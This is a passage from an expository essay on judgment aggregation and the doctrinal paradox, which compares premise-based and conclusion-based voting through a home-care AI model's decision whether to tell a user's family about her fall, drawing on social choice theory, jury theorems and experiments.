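With an odd number of people and logically independent premises, the premise-based procedure satisfies universal domain, anonymity and collective rationality, but it violates independence. Suppose the modeled user changes her mind about the danger and now rejects *p* as well as *q*. She still rejects *r*, so nobody's judgment on *r* has changed. But *p* now has only one supporter, so the assistant no longer calls.

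This may not be a defect. Grossi and Pigozzi quote Mongin's complaint that independence is itself irrational, because a society should consider why people accept a proposition and not only whether they accept it.

The conclusion-based procedure gives up completeness because it produces no judgment on *p* or *q*. List describes this as choosing a smaller agenda. If the agenda contains only *r* and not-*r*, an ordinary majority vote satisfies every condition. So this incompleteness matters only if the assistant needs a judgment on *p* or *q* for another purpose, such as explaining itself or making a later decision.

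### Answering for a decision

Pettit (2001) makes the main philosophical case for voting on premises in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. He starts from the idea that nobody should have arbitrary power over another person's life. People affected by a decision must therefore be able to contest it. To do so, they must be able to learn the reasons for it, argue that a reason is false or irrelevant, and expect a good argument to make a difference. That is possible only if the decision depends on the stated reasons. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can take its words at face value and hold it to them later.

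A body that votes on premises meets this standard. In a body that votes on conclusions, the result depends on how many members accept each reason and on how much those groups overlap, and Pettit regards the overlap as irrelevant to a challenge. Suppose the assistant did not call and the daughter wants to know why. She could argue that the fall was serious and that her mother's request allowed for emergencies, but a majority of the modeled stakeholders already accepts each claim, so she has nothing left to prove.

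Most of Pettit's examples are workplaces, courts and governments, but one closely resembles an AI system that contains models of several people. He imagines himself as several selves deciding whether to buy a Volvo. His economic self wants a car but thinks a Volvo is too expensive. His ecological self does not want a car but thinks a Volvo is the best kind, and his social self wants both a car and a Volvo. If he let a majority of his selves decide the purchase, he would not buy the Volvo, yet when questioned he would defend every consideration in favor of buying it. At best, other people would take him for "a multitude of disorganised voices".

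Courts manage without a single collective rationale because each judge can publish a separate opinion. Pettit still prefers to hold the group itself answerable, since it outlasts its members and is often too large for anyone to question them one by one. An assistant that models three stakeholders could, like a court, report the reasons it attributes to each. But the real doctor might disown those reasons, and the assistant itself acted and will have to act again.

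Pettit's argument is a stronger case for consistent collective reasons than for the premise-based procedure. He lets a group keep the majority's conclusion and revise a premise instead, and he relies on this when any one premise is enough for the conclusion. In the criminal appeal, for example, voting on the premises denies relief that two of the three judges think the defendant deserves. Pettit suggests that such a court could revise one of its votes on the grounds, vote on the single proposition that at least one ground holds, or dismiss a ground only if every judge rejects it. Revising a vote afterward undermines his own argument, because a court that chose a premise to fit its decision may just adopt another if that premise is refuted. Requiring unanimity to dismiss a ground avoids this problem if the court sets the rule in advance.

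### Three decisions in one week

Some groups have no agreed reasons and see no need for any. Pettit replies that they still build up a record of decisions, which limits what they can consistently decide next. To test this, suppose an assistant that uses only the conclusion-based procedure faces two more decisions after Monday's fall. It should book a medical check-up if and only if the fall signals a serious health risk (*p*), and it should list the fall in the family's weekly summary if and only if telling them respects the user's privacy (*q*).

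| Decision | Depends on | Daughter | User | Doctor | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: call the family | *p* and *q* | yes | no | no | no |
| Tuesday: book a check-up | *p* | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Friday: list the fall in the summary | *q* | yes | no | yes | yes |

On Monday the assistant does not tell the family about the fall. On Tuesday it treats the fall as serious, and on Friday it treats the news as something the family may be told. Its silence on Monday makes sense only if the fall was harmless or the news was private, and its later actions contradict both explanations, even though it never voted on a premise.

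An assistant that votes on *p* and *q* once and reuses the results will call on Monday, book the check-up on Tuesday and list the fall on Friday. If the check-up shows that the fall was harmless, correcting *p* will correct every later decision that relies on it. Reusing the results also spreads mistakes, because a wrong judgment on *p* leads to both a needless call and a needless appointment.

The conclusion-based assistant could instead treat its earlier decisions as binding. Because it stayed silent on Monday and booked a check-up on Tuesday, it would have to leave the fall out of Friday's summary. That would be consistent, but what the family learned would depend on the order in which the decisions came up. Consistency over time matters more for a home-care assistant, which deals with the same few people every day, than for a system that makes one decision and never returns to the subject.

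### A decision that everyone rejects

One argument for voting on the conclusion is that people have to live with the outcome, which for the user is whether her family hears about the fall. On what List calls the minimal liberal account, deciding reasons collectively is often unnecessary, infeasible and undesirable. If enough people agree on what to do, an official reason has no practical use. They may never agree on one, and announcing one can offend people who were content with the decision. Voting on the conclusion also requires only one answer from each person.

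Premise voting, by contrast, can reach a conclusion that a majority of stakeholders, and sometimes all of them, reject. Suppose the assistant must decide whether to switch on a camera in the user's bedroom at night. All three stakeholders agree that it should do so if and only if night-time falls are a serious risk, the camera would detect them reliably, and the intrusion is tolerable.

| Modeled stakeholder | Serious risk | Reliable camera | Tolerable intrusion | Switch it on |
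|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | yes | no | yes | no |
| User | yes | yes | no | no |
| Doctor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each premise wins by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure the assistant films the user in her bedroom, although all three people reject this. List and Pettit's example of the company with the safety device follows the same pattern. This result doesn't violate the unanimity preservation condition in the impossibility theorems, because that condition applies only when everyone holds the same judgment set, and the three people here reject the filming for different reasons.

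*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) studies when a group can avoid such results. "Paretian" refers to the Pareto principle, which requires a group to choose an outcome that every member prefers. When a decision requires all of *K* premises, the group can avoid the conflict by accepting a premise only if more than a share 1 − 1/*K* of the members support it. With three premises, the share is two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted premise, so if all three are accepted, at least one member must accept all three and therefore the conclusion. With two premises, a simple majority is enough, which is why the daughter supports the call in the original home-care case. With three premises and only three stakeholders, however, all three stakeholders must support a premise, so any one of them can veto it.

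Higher thresholds stop working when the connection rule is more complicated. Suppose the assistant should alert the doctor's office if the user shows at least three of four warning signs: dizziness, confusion, poor sleep and missed meals. The daughter sees dizziness and confusion, the user reports confusion and poor sleep, and the doctor sees dizziness and poor sleep. Each counts two signs and opposes an alert, but three signs have majority support, so under premise voting the assistant sends one. Requiring unanimity on each sign would prevent that alert, but it fails if all three people also notice missed meals. Each then counts three signs and wants an alert, but only missed meals has unanimous support, so the assistant does nothing.

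Nehring proves that no choice of thresholds solves this problem for every decision. When a decision has at least four premises and requires a set number of them to hold, more than one but fewer than all, every non-dictatorial rule that judges the premises separately will sometimes override a unanimous verdict. The same is true of any decision with at least five premises if none is necessary or sufficient by itself. Nehring assumes that the premises are logically independent and that extra support for a premise never counts against it or against the action. Grossi and Pigozzi describe the conflict as affecting all anonymous or non-dictatorial rules, which is too broad, since the two-thirds threshold in the camera case is anonymous and avoids it.

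Dividing the premises among experts creates the same danger. Suppose the assistant lets the doctor decide *p* and the user decide *q*. The doctor thinks the fall is serious but the news is private, the user thinks the reverse, and the daughter rejects both premises. All three oppose a call, but the assistant calls because the doctor accepts *p* and the user accepts *q*. Nehring shows that such cases can be ruled out only if any two groups that can settle different premises share a member. If weighted majority votes decide the premises, the weights must let the same groups win on every premise, so the assistant cannot give the doctor more influence on medicine and the user more on privacy.

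Nehring argues that whether it is wrong to override a conclusion that every member shares depends on why the members are deciding. Two partners who both expect an investment to lose money should not make it with their own savings, even if votes on the separate premises favor it, because overriding them would be paternalistic. When trustees invest for a child, however, their judgments serve as information. If the evidence for each premise is separate, the votes on the premises already contain everything relevant, and knowing that each trustee doubts a different one adds nothing. Nehring does not settle cases that mix self-interest with responsibility.

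The camera is such a mixed case, since it would monitor the user, while the doctor acts more like a trustee. The user's interest seems decisive. If she and the two people responsible for her all oppose the camera, it is hard to see whom the assistant would be serving by switching it on.

### Agreement on action without agreed reasons

When any one of several premises is enough to justify an action, premise voting can block the action even if everyone wants it. In List's example, three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Each reason loses by two votes to one, so premise voting leaves the habitat unprotected.

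A middle position is what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a particular action without settling the deeper reasons for it. List extends the idea to collective decisions in general. He notes that Sunstein applied it only to judicial decisions and defends public deliberation in politics.

After the fall, all three modeled stakeholders might agree that the assistant should wait ten minutes and ask the user again. The daughter wants another chance to notice confusion, the user wants to keep control of the decision, and the doctor knows that some symptoms appear late. The assistant can act without deciding which of them is right.

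Voting on the conclusion causes a problem when the AI has to explain the decision or extend it to a new situation. The AI can truthfully report that all three modeled stakeholders approved and list their different reasons, but it has not adopted any of those reasons itself. If the user then says that she is tired and wants no more questions, the earlier agreement doesn't settle whether to ask again, because the daughter's reason for asking still applies while the user's now counts against it.

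A designer could combine the two approaches by following a unanimous verdict when there is one and voting on the premises otherwise. Nehring's remark that there is "no need for legitimation without contestation" gives some support for this. But the combination would be unstable. Suppose 101 people consider the camera, and each rejects exactly one of the three premises, with the rejections spread almost evenly. Everyone opposes the camera, so it stays off. If one person then comes to accept all three premises, the verdict is no longer unanimous, so the assistant goes by the vote on the premises. Each premise has a majority, and the assistant switches the camera on against the judgment of the other 100 people. If the assistant instead followed any verdict with more than, say, 80% support, one person's change of mind could still flip the decision, but at a different level of support.

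Another compromise is to vote on some reasons and leave others private. List treats John Rawls's political liberalism as an example, since Rawls would have a society settle the political considerations that people of different outlooks can share and leave metaphysical ones alone. The assistant could have the stakeholders vote on medical facts and on what the user's request covered, but not on what adult children owe their parents. The result would then depend partly on who chose which reasons to put to a vote.

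### Disputes over the connection rule

So far everyone has accepted the same connection rule. Now suppose the daughter and the doctor think a serious fall is enough to justify a call, whatever the user asked for. All three people accept *p* and reject *q*. The daughter and the doctor accept *r*, and the user rejects it. If the designer has fixed the rule as "*r* if and only if *p* and *q*", premise voting results in no call. The three people disagree only about the rule, and the assistant hasn't taken a vote on that. The assistant would also classify the daughter's and the doctor's judgments as inconsistent, although both follow from a different rule.

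The conclusion-based procedure handles this case easily, because it lets people reach *r* by any rule they like. The assistant counts two votes for calling, so it calls.

The designer can keep premise voting by putting the rule on the agenda. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show how to do this for any dispute over how variables are connected. In their example, experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its economic output. Output should equal productivity per worker times the number of workers, but an expert might believe a different formula. Dietrich and List add a variable for which formula is correct and count an expert's judgments as consistent if the figures fit the formula the expert selects.

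The added proposition could be *s*, that a serious fall is enough reason by itself to call. The assistant should then call if and only if *p* is true and at least one of *q* and *s* is true. All three people accept *p*, and the daughter and the doctor outvote the user on *s*, so premise voting now results in a call. The assistant can tell the user which rule it followed, and she can argue against it. The impossibility result for agendas that include the connection rule does not apply here, because it covers only independent rules and premise voting is not independent.

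Majority votes on *p*, *q* and *s* can lead to a conclusion that most stakeholders reject, but never to one that all of them reject. This connection rule has one of the few forms for which Nehring proves that guarantee.

| Modeled stakeholder | *p*: serious health risk | *q*: respects her privacy | *s*: a serious fall is enough | *r*: tell the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | yes | no | yes | yes |
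| User | yes | no | no | no |
| Doctor | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | no | yes |

Two of the three people want the assistant to call, but *q* and *s* both lose, so under premise voting it does not call. The daughter thinks privacy is irrelevant after a serious fall, yet her vote on privacy blocks the call. If she had accepted *q*, the assistant would have called. Asking everyone about every premise gives people influence over questions they think should not matter, and that influence can lead to a decision they oppose.

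The three people might also each favor a different rule, leaving none with a majority, if the user holds that nobody should be called while she is conscious and able to refuse. Dietrich and List note that a group can use different methods for different questions, such as choosing the most popular rule while averaging numerical estimates. But with one vote for each rule, the designer would still need a tie-breaker, which could decide whether the assistant calls.

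### Which procedure people prefer

If theory does not settle the choice, a designer might ask people which procedure they want. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon gave 1,092 people a story about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a job that required someone both young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought the employee was trilingual, but only two thought both. Participants saw the two voting procedures side by side and rated which one they agreed with more.

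Each participant read one of four versions. The job was either coveted or one that nobody wanted. In half the versions, strong management experience replaced speaking three languages as a criterion, because few young people have such experience. The percentages are the shares of participants who preferred separate votes on the criteria, which would give the employee the job.

| Job | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
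|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted | 50% | 52% |

Participants favored separate votes more when the result was good for the employee, and slightly more when the two criteria rarely occurred together. Perceived simplicity had a much larger effect. On average, participants found a single vote on the conclusion simpler, and those who found it simpler tended to prefer it.

*Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009) reports two follow-up experiments that tested whether the same person would switch procedures when the wording changed. In the first, 260 participants read seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was competent and motivated, and later saw the same pattern of answers about whether an employee was incompetent and unmotivated. The share who reached the conclusion given by voting on the premises was 61% with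 the positive wording and 45% with the negative wording. In the second, 244 other participants judged whether an employee was competent *or* motivated, so that voting on the conclusion favored the employee. With this wording, 57% reached the conclusion-based result, compared with 44% when the wording was "incompetent or unmotivated". In both experiments, people moved toward whichever procedure favored the employee. However, every participant saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed.

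Preferring a procedure in advance is different from accepting its result. Bonnefon cites earlier research in which juries that settled the evidence before turning to the verdict worked more thoroughly and were more satisfied. In a related experiment by Kameda, people who disagreed with the group's decision came closer to accepting it if the group had discussed the elements separately. These findings give premise voting some support that the preference ratings do not.

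The evidence is limited. Bonnefon (2011) noted that behavioral psychologists had studied the paradox far less than theorists had. His participants also judged a stranger's case, without the user's stake in whether her family hears about a fall. Still, a designer who asks stakeholders to choose a procedure should not expect a stable answer. Their choice may depend on whether the question describes the fall as serious or harmless, and on whether they see a call to the family as help or as an intrusion.

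## How often the two procedures disagree and which is more accurate

If the two procedures almost never disagreed, a designer could use the one that takes fewer resources. Data on how often they disagree are scarce because, as Liu and Xia (2022) point out in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, the classic cases come from courts and similar bodies, which decide rarely and guard their privacy. Most of what theorists know about this therefore comes from probability models.

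### Why consulting more people does not help

The standard model comes from *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002, final version 2005). With an odd number of people and the rule "*r* if and only if *p* and *q*", the procedures disagree exactly when more than half the people accept *p*, more than half accept *q*, and fewer than half accept both. List assumes that each person has the same fixed probabilities of holding each of the four possible judgment sets, and that people form their judgments independently.

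As the group grows, the actual share of people with each judgment set gets closer to the expected share. If the expected shares meet all three conditions, the chance of a conflict approaches 100%. If they clearly fail any of them, it approaches zero. Only borderline cases, in which some expected share is exactly half, can end up in between. For example, if all four judgment sets are equally likely, *p* and *q* each have a 50% chance of getting a majority, but a large group almost never has a majority for both together. The chance of a conflict then approaches 25%.

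If each modeled stakeholder accepts *p* with probability 0.7 and, independently, *q* with probability 0.7, then on average 49% accept both premises, 21% accept only *p*, 21% accept only *q*, and 9% accept neither. With three stakeholders, the two procedures conflict only if one stakeholder accepts both premises, one accepts only *p*, and one accepts only *q*. This can happen in six orders, so the chance is 6 × 0.49 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 13%. In a large group, each premise almost certainly has a majority, so the procedures conflict if fewer than half of the stakeholders accept both. The chance of that is about 58% with 101 stakeholders, 74% with 1,001, and 98% with 10,001.

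No court has 10,001 judges, but an AI developer can easily model that many people. Modeling more people lets the system estimate the population's opinions more precisely. In this example, the conflict exists in the population's opinions, though a small sample may miss it by chance.

The example converges slowly because 49% is close to half. List also considers a population in which 33% of people hold each of the three judgment sets in the home-care table and 1% reject everything. The chance of a conflict is 22% with three people, 62% with 11 and 91% with 31. In another case, 55% accept both premises, 20% accept only *p* and 20% accept only *q*. There, the chance rises from 13% with three people to 30% with 11, then falls to 16% with 101 and below 0.1% with 1,001.

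Conflict is more likely to persist when there are more premises. If an action requires *k* premises and each person accepts each one independently with probability *a*, the expected share who accept them all is *a* to the power *k*. That share exceeds half only if *a* is above 71% for two premises, 79% for three, 87% for five and 93% for ten. So an assistant working through a long checklist could find a majority against acting even though there is broad agreement on every item.

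Modeled daughters, users and doctors probably have different probabilities, although List assumes they have the same ones. Liu and Xia let people's underlying leanings differ and depend on each other in any way, as long as the remaining random variation is independent and everyone has some chance of holding each judgment set. Their theorem covers any number of premises and any connection rule. For the home-care rule with majority voting and at least three people, the chance of a conflict in most cases either shrinks exponentially as the group grows or stays above some fixed level, depending roughly on the average of everyone's probabilities.

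List cites a result that Condorcet's cycles disappear as the electorate grows if each voter is even slightly more likely to put the best of three options first than either of the others. But when both premises are true, a similarly modest tendency to be right about *p* and *q* makes a judgment conflict practically certain in a large group. The rarity of cycles in real elections therefore gives a designer who collects judgments little reason to expect few judgment conflicts. List's one piece of real-world evidence is a study of a 1990 referendum in California, where voters accepted two environmental propositions and rejected a third. Fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had supported that combination. The ballot contained no further proposition that depended on those three, so no contradiction arose, but a separate vote on the winning combination would presumably have failed.

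### When one answer predicts the other

The 70% example assumes that people's judgments on *p* and *q* are uncorrelated, meaning that one answer does not help to predict the other. Even a small positive correlation can reverse the result. If 70% of people accept each premise, the expected share who accept both is 49% plus 21 percentage points times the correlation. A correlation of 0.05 brings that share just above half, so the chance of a conflict approaches zero instead of 100% as the group grows.

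| Correlation between *p* and *q* | Expected to accept both | Conflict with 3 people | With 101 | With 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 45% | 17% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 49% | 13% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 9% | 26% | 2% |

At a correlation of 1, everyone accepts both premises or neither, and the procedures always agree.

In the home-care case, the correlation between the premises could be positive or negative. Someone who wants the family to know may find reasons to accept both premises, which would make it positive. But a serious fall is more sensitive medical news than a stumble, so the people who accept *p* may be the ones who think the user would want it kept private. A designer can measure the correlation in the modeled answers. That measurement may be misleading if a language model chooses an action first and then supplies premises to match, because the models would then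 conflict less often than the people they represent.

### Accuracy when the premises are true or false

The calculations so far concern how often people accept a premise, not whether they are right. If the premises have true answers, a designer can also ask which procedure reaches the correct decision more often. Bovens and Rabinowicz answer this in *Democracy and Argument* using Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to independent voters who each have the same probability *a* of being right. If *a* is above 50%, the probability *M* that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

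For three voters, *M* is *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. If *a* is 0.7, *M* is 0.784. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the voters can differ in accuracy if their average is above 50%, and that they can follow a common opinion leader to a limited extent. Stakeholder models that all run on one language model could exceed that limit.

Applying the theorem to two premises requires further assumptions. A person's chance of being right must be the same for *p* and *q*, whether the premise is true or false, and being right about one must not affect the chance of being right about the other. With three stakeholders and *a* = 0.7, the premise-based procedure then has the following accuracy.

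- If both premises are true, the assistant should call, and it does so only if both majorities are right. The probability is *M*², or 61%.
- If one premise is true, the assistant should not call. It makes a mistake only if the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, so its accuracy is 1 − *M*(1 − *M*), or 83%.
- If neither is true, it makes a mistake only if both majorities are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − *M*)², or 95%.

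For the conclusion-based procedure, replacing *M* with *a* in the same formulas gives one person's accuracy about *r*. The majority's accuracy follows from that.

| True premises | One person's accuracy about *r* | Premise-based, 3 people | Conclusion-based, 3 people | Premise-based, in the limit | Conclusion-based, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | 61% | 49% | 100% | 0% |
| One | 79% | 83% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
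| Neither | 91% | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The limit is zero even though everyone is right about each premise 70% of the time. When both premises are true, a person must get both right to support the call, and only 49% of people do. Since that is below half, adding people makes the majority on *r* less accurate. If individuals were right about each premise more than 71% of the time, this limit would also be 100%.

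When both premises are true and three people vote, the procedures differ in accuracy by 13 percentage points, which is also the chance of a conflict in the earlier example. The two figures match because only premise-based voting leads to a call when the procedures disagree. The conclusion-based procedure is therefore wrong in every disagreement if both premises are true, and the premise-based one is wrong otherwise.

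Which procedure is more accurate overall thus depends on how often a call is warranted. With three people and two independent premises that are each true in half of all cases, the procedures are almost equally accurate, at 80.7% for voting on premises and 80.9% for voting on the conclusion. If each premise is true in only 30% of cases, voting on the conclusion is more accurate (89% to 87%). If each is true in 70% of cases, voting on premises is more accurate (74% to 70%). The gap is much larger in a large group. With 101 people and premises that are true half the time, voting on premises is right more than 99.9% of the time and voting on the conclusion 85.5%. Bovens and Rabinowicz find more generally that voting on the conclusion does better when there are few voters, individual accuracy is low and the premises are rarely true.

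A home-care assistant that consults three models about mostly harmless falls is in that position, so accuracy alone slightly favors voting on the conclusion. But accuracy weights all mistakes equally. When a call is warranted, the assistant fails to make it 51% of the time under the conclusion-based procedure and 39% under the premise-based one. When only one premise is true, it makes a needless call 11% of the time under the conclusion-based procedure and 17% under the premise-based one. A designer who thinks a missed emergency is much worse than an unwanted call could reasonably choose the premise-based procedure even where it makes more mistakes in total.

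### Right for the right reasons

Some of these correct decisions are lucky. Suppose the fall is serious but a call would violate the user's privacy. If the assistant concludes that the fall is harmless and that a call would respect her privacy, it correctly decides not to call, even though it is wrong about both premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish reaching the right answer from reaching it for the right reasons. The latter also requires a correct judgment on each premise.

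By this stricter standard, the premise-based procedure is never worse. It succeeds if a majority is right about *p* and a majority, not necessarily the same one, is right about *q*. The conclusion-based procedure succeeds only if a majority of people are each right about both, which also guarantees that the premise-based procedure succeeds. In the example with three people, the premise-based procedure succeeds 61% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 49%, whichever premises are true. As the group grows, these rates approach 100% and 0%.

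Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) object in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth* that this comparison is unfair. If the three stakeholders hold three different judgment sets, no set has a majority, and Bovens and Rabinowicz count the case as a failure. Hartmann and Sprenger instead compare premise voting with a rule that adopts the complete judgment set with the most supporters and breaks ties by a fixed convention. In the example, this change raises the rival rule's accuracy from 49% to 57%, still below the 61% for premise voting. They prove that, under some reasonable constraints, no rival rule is more likely than premise voting to get every judgment right.

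The reasons behind a decision don't always matter. In one of Hartmann and Sprenger's examples, a city rejects a new harbor because it expects no profit, then learns that the harbor would have been profitable but would have damaged a marine reserve. The decision was right, and the mistaken reason did no harm. Reasons matter more if someone can use them to contest the decision, or if they affect the decision-maker's reputation. They also matter when the assistant reuses a judgment. If it decides correctly by luck on Monday, it may still have a false belief about the fall when it makes another decision on Tuesday.

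Bovens and Rabinowicz add that for people who value collective knowledge, not just correct decisions, the better procedure depends on how knowledge is defined. Premise voting is better if knowledge means true belief with the right reasons. But some philosophers define knowledge as true belief that comes from a reliable method, and by that definition the conclusion-based procedure is better in the cases where it is right more often.

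### Using the size of each majority

Both procedures throw away information, because a vote of 51 to 50 on a premise counts the same as a unanimous one. In *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger compare them with a compromise called fusion, which adopts the consistent judgment set closest to the average of everyone's answers. When both premises are true, very large groups using premise voting reach the right conclusion if individual accuracy on each premise is above 50%. The threshold is about 62% for fusion and about 71% for conclusion voting. Above roughly 75% accuracy, the three rules barely differ. Below that, premise voting is the safest choice for large groups, while either of the others may do better in small ones.

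Hartmann and colleagues also work out how an ideal decision-maker would use the votes. It would start with a probability for each premise, update it on the votes with Bayes' theorem, and choose the action with the best expected result. Under their assumptions, it needs only the number of votes for each of the two premises, and the votes on the conclusion add no further information.

This supports collecting judgments on the premises, but it does not always support the premise-based decision. In the original home-care case, each premise wins by two votes to one. Suppose that each premise had a 50% chance of being true before the vote and that each stakeholder is right 70% of the time. One "yes" cancels the "no", so the remaining "yes" makes each premise 70% likely. The chance that both are true is then 49%, compared with 21% for *p* alone, 21% for *q* alone and 9% for neither. "Both true"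 is therefore the best guess about the whole situation, but calling is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If a missed emergency is even a little worse than a needless call, the assistant should still call.

To use this method, the designer has to estimate how accurate people are and how likely each premise is to be true before anyone votes. If the designer wrongly assumes that everyone is guessing, even a unanimous vote has no effect, and if the designer wrongly assumes an accuracy below 50%, the method treats a vote for a premise as evidence against it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the method mainly where accuracy is measurable, as with scientific instruments. A developer might measure a modeled doctor's accuracy on past falls with recorded medical outcomes, but measuring anyone's accuracy about what the user meant by privacy would be harder.

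### Counting support for reasoning steps

Experiments with language models partially test whether counting support for reasons improves answers. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four language models each write three solutions to each question. Another model broke the 12 solutions into steps, recorded which steps supported which, and helped merge steps that meant the same thing. The four models were solving problems and didn't represent stakeholders.

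The method gives a basic fact a weight equal to the share of solutions that state it. For a later step, it multiplies the share of solutions that state the step by the average weight of the step's best-supported set of premises. For example, if 8 of 12 solutions state a step and those premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The method selects the answer with the greatest weight. It falls between the two voting procedures because an answer's weight depends on both the support for its reasons and the number of solutions that reach it.

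Across seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, stories and logic, Reasoning Consensus was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote on the answers and 69.5% and 70.3% for two methods in which the models discuss their solutions. Reasoning Consensus and the majority vote were both right or both wrong in about 96% of cases. The step counts helped most when the vote was tied. Breaking ties with them gave the right answer 8.6 percentage points more often than choosing at random. In one tax question, the 12 solutions split evenly, but only two of them contained the miscalculation behind the best-supported argument for the wrong answer.

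The new method was as accurate as majority voting but generated about four times as much text. Its main benefit to users was readability. In a study with 18 participants, people took a median of 3.4 minutes per question to find the main reasoning and the point where two answers diverged, compared with 5.1 minutes when they had vote tallies. They were no more accurate, but 14 of the 18 preferred the new format. These results support the accountability argument for collecting reasons more than the accuracy argument.

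Judging the quality of the reasons seems to improve answers more than counting how many solutions contain them. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a separate model examine the points where solutions diverged and choose the better-supported branch. This beat majority voting by about three percentage points on average across four benchmarks, partly because the model could choose a correct minority answer. Such an auditor would improve a home-care assistant's medical reasoning, but would also let one model overrule the stakeholders.

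### Questions without an answer key

All of these benchmarks have known answers, and the jury theorem assumes there is a truth for voters to find. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that some questions have no such truth, because the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. They add that voters often see it differently. People on the losing side may respect a decision and still think it was wrong by the group's own goals.

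The table of accuracies may not apply to *s*, the earlier proposition that a serious fall is by itself enough reason to call. If the truth of *s* depends only on what the stakeholders decide, nobody can be 70% accurate about it, so the table does not apply. If *s* has an answer independent of them, the designer still has no answer key for checking whether their accuracy is above 50%. Below that level, the jury theorem reverses. If three people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time, and adding similar people lowers that figure further. None of this affects how often the procedures conflict, which depends on what people accept, whether or not they are right.

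The premises of one decision may also differ in kind. Later events may show whether the fall was serious. The user knows better than the other stakeholders what she meant by her request, so the assumption of equal accuracy fails for that premise. A vote on *s* may be justified only because the stakeholders are entitled to a say. The designer can still put all three premises to a vote and derive the action from the results, but greater accuracy is a good reason for voting on whether the fall was serious and a weak reason for voting on *s*.

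## Choosing a whole set of answers by order, distance or argument

Premise-based voting gives up independence by using the votes on *p* and *q* to decide *r*. Other rules also give up independence, but they choose one complete and consistent judgment set for the whole agenda. They do this by taking the questions in a fixed order, measuring the distance between judgment sets, or comparing arguments. On the home-care profile, these methods give different answers on whether to call the family.

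### Settling the questions in a fixed order

Under sequential priority, the assistant takes the propositions one at a time in a fixed order. If its earlier decisions settle the next proposition, it accepts the answer they imply. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote of the stakeholders. With an odd number of stakeholders, the result is always complete and consistent, because the assistant takes a vote only when both answers fit its earlier decisions.

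If the assistant decides in the order *p*, *q*, *r*, it accepts both premises by two votes to one, and the connection rule then requires a call. If it decides in the order *r*, *p*, *q*, it first rejects the call and then accepts that the fall is serious. Those two decisions are consistent only if a call would violate the user's privacy, so the assistant rejects *q*, even though the daughter and the doctor accept it.

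| Order | *p*: serious health risk | *q*: respects her privacy | *r*: tell the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, *r* or *q*, *p*, *r* | yes | yes | yes |
| *r*, *p*, *q* or *p*, *r*, *q* | yes | no | no |
| *r*, *q*, *p* or *q*, *r*, *p* | no | yes | no |

In every order, the last proposition goes against the majority vote on it. The first row is premise-based voting. The other two orders lead to the same action as conclusion-based voting but also give reasons, which depend on the order. If the daughter asks why nobody called her, the assistant will cite her mother's privacy in one case and say the fall was harmless in the other, though each explanation contradicts a majority.

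List (2004), in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*, proves that the order can change the result if and only if the decision-maker violates certain standards of rationality, and that groups cannot always meet those standards. In the home-care case, the violation is that the majority judgments are inconsistent. If they were consistent, all six orders would give the same answer. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, apply the same idea to individuals. They explain framing effects, in which redescribing a problem changes someone's choice, as cases where the person considers the relevant propositions in a different order.

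A designer can defend putting reasons before actions, since people usually act on reasons. But a home-care assistant does not always control the order in which decisions come up. A designer can limit the harm from a bad order by restricting which questions can affect one another. *Sequential aggregation judgments* (Peleg and Zamir, 2016) constructs a sequential procedure that treats everyone alike, respects unanimity and keeps a weaker form of independence, in which the group's judgment on a proposition may depend on judgments about other propositions only if the agenda makes them relevant to it. Under such a procedure, votes about an unrelated matter such as the heating could not affect the call.

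### The closest consistent set of answers

Another method is to choose the consistent judgment set closest to all the individual ones. Computer scientists developed it to combine databases that contradicted one another, and the fusion rule that Hartmann and colleagues tested is based on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies it to the court case. The usual measure of closeness is the Hamming distance, the number of propositions on which two judgment sets differ. For example, the daughter and the user disagree about *q* and *r*, so their distance is 2.

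| Possible collective judgment set | Distance from daughter | From user | From doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all three | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accept only *p* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Accept only *q* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Accept none | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The minisum rule, which minimizes the total, rules out only the last row. The other three sets, which are the daughter's, the user's and the doctor's own, are tied. They differ on whether to call, so the assistant still needs a tie-breaker. A default of not calling would settle the action but not whether the fall was serious.

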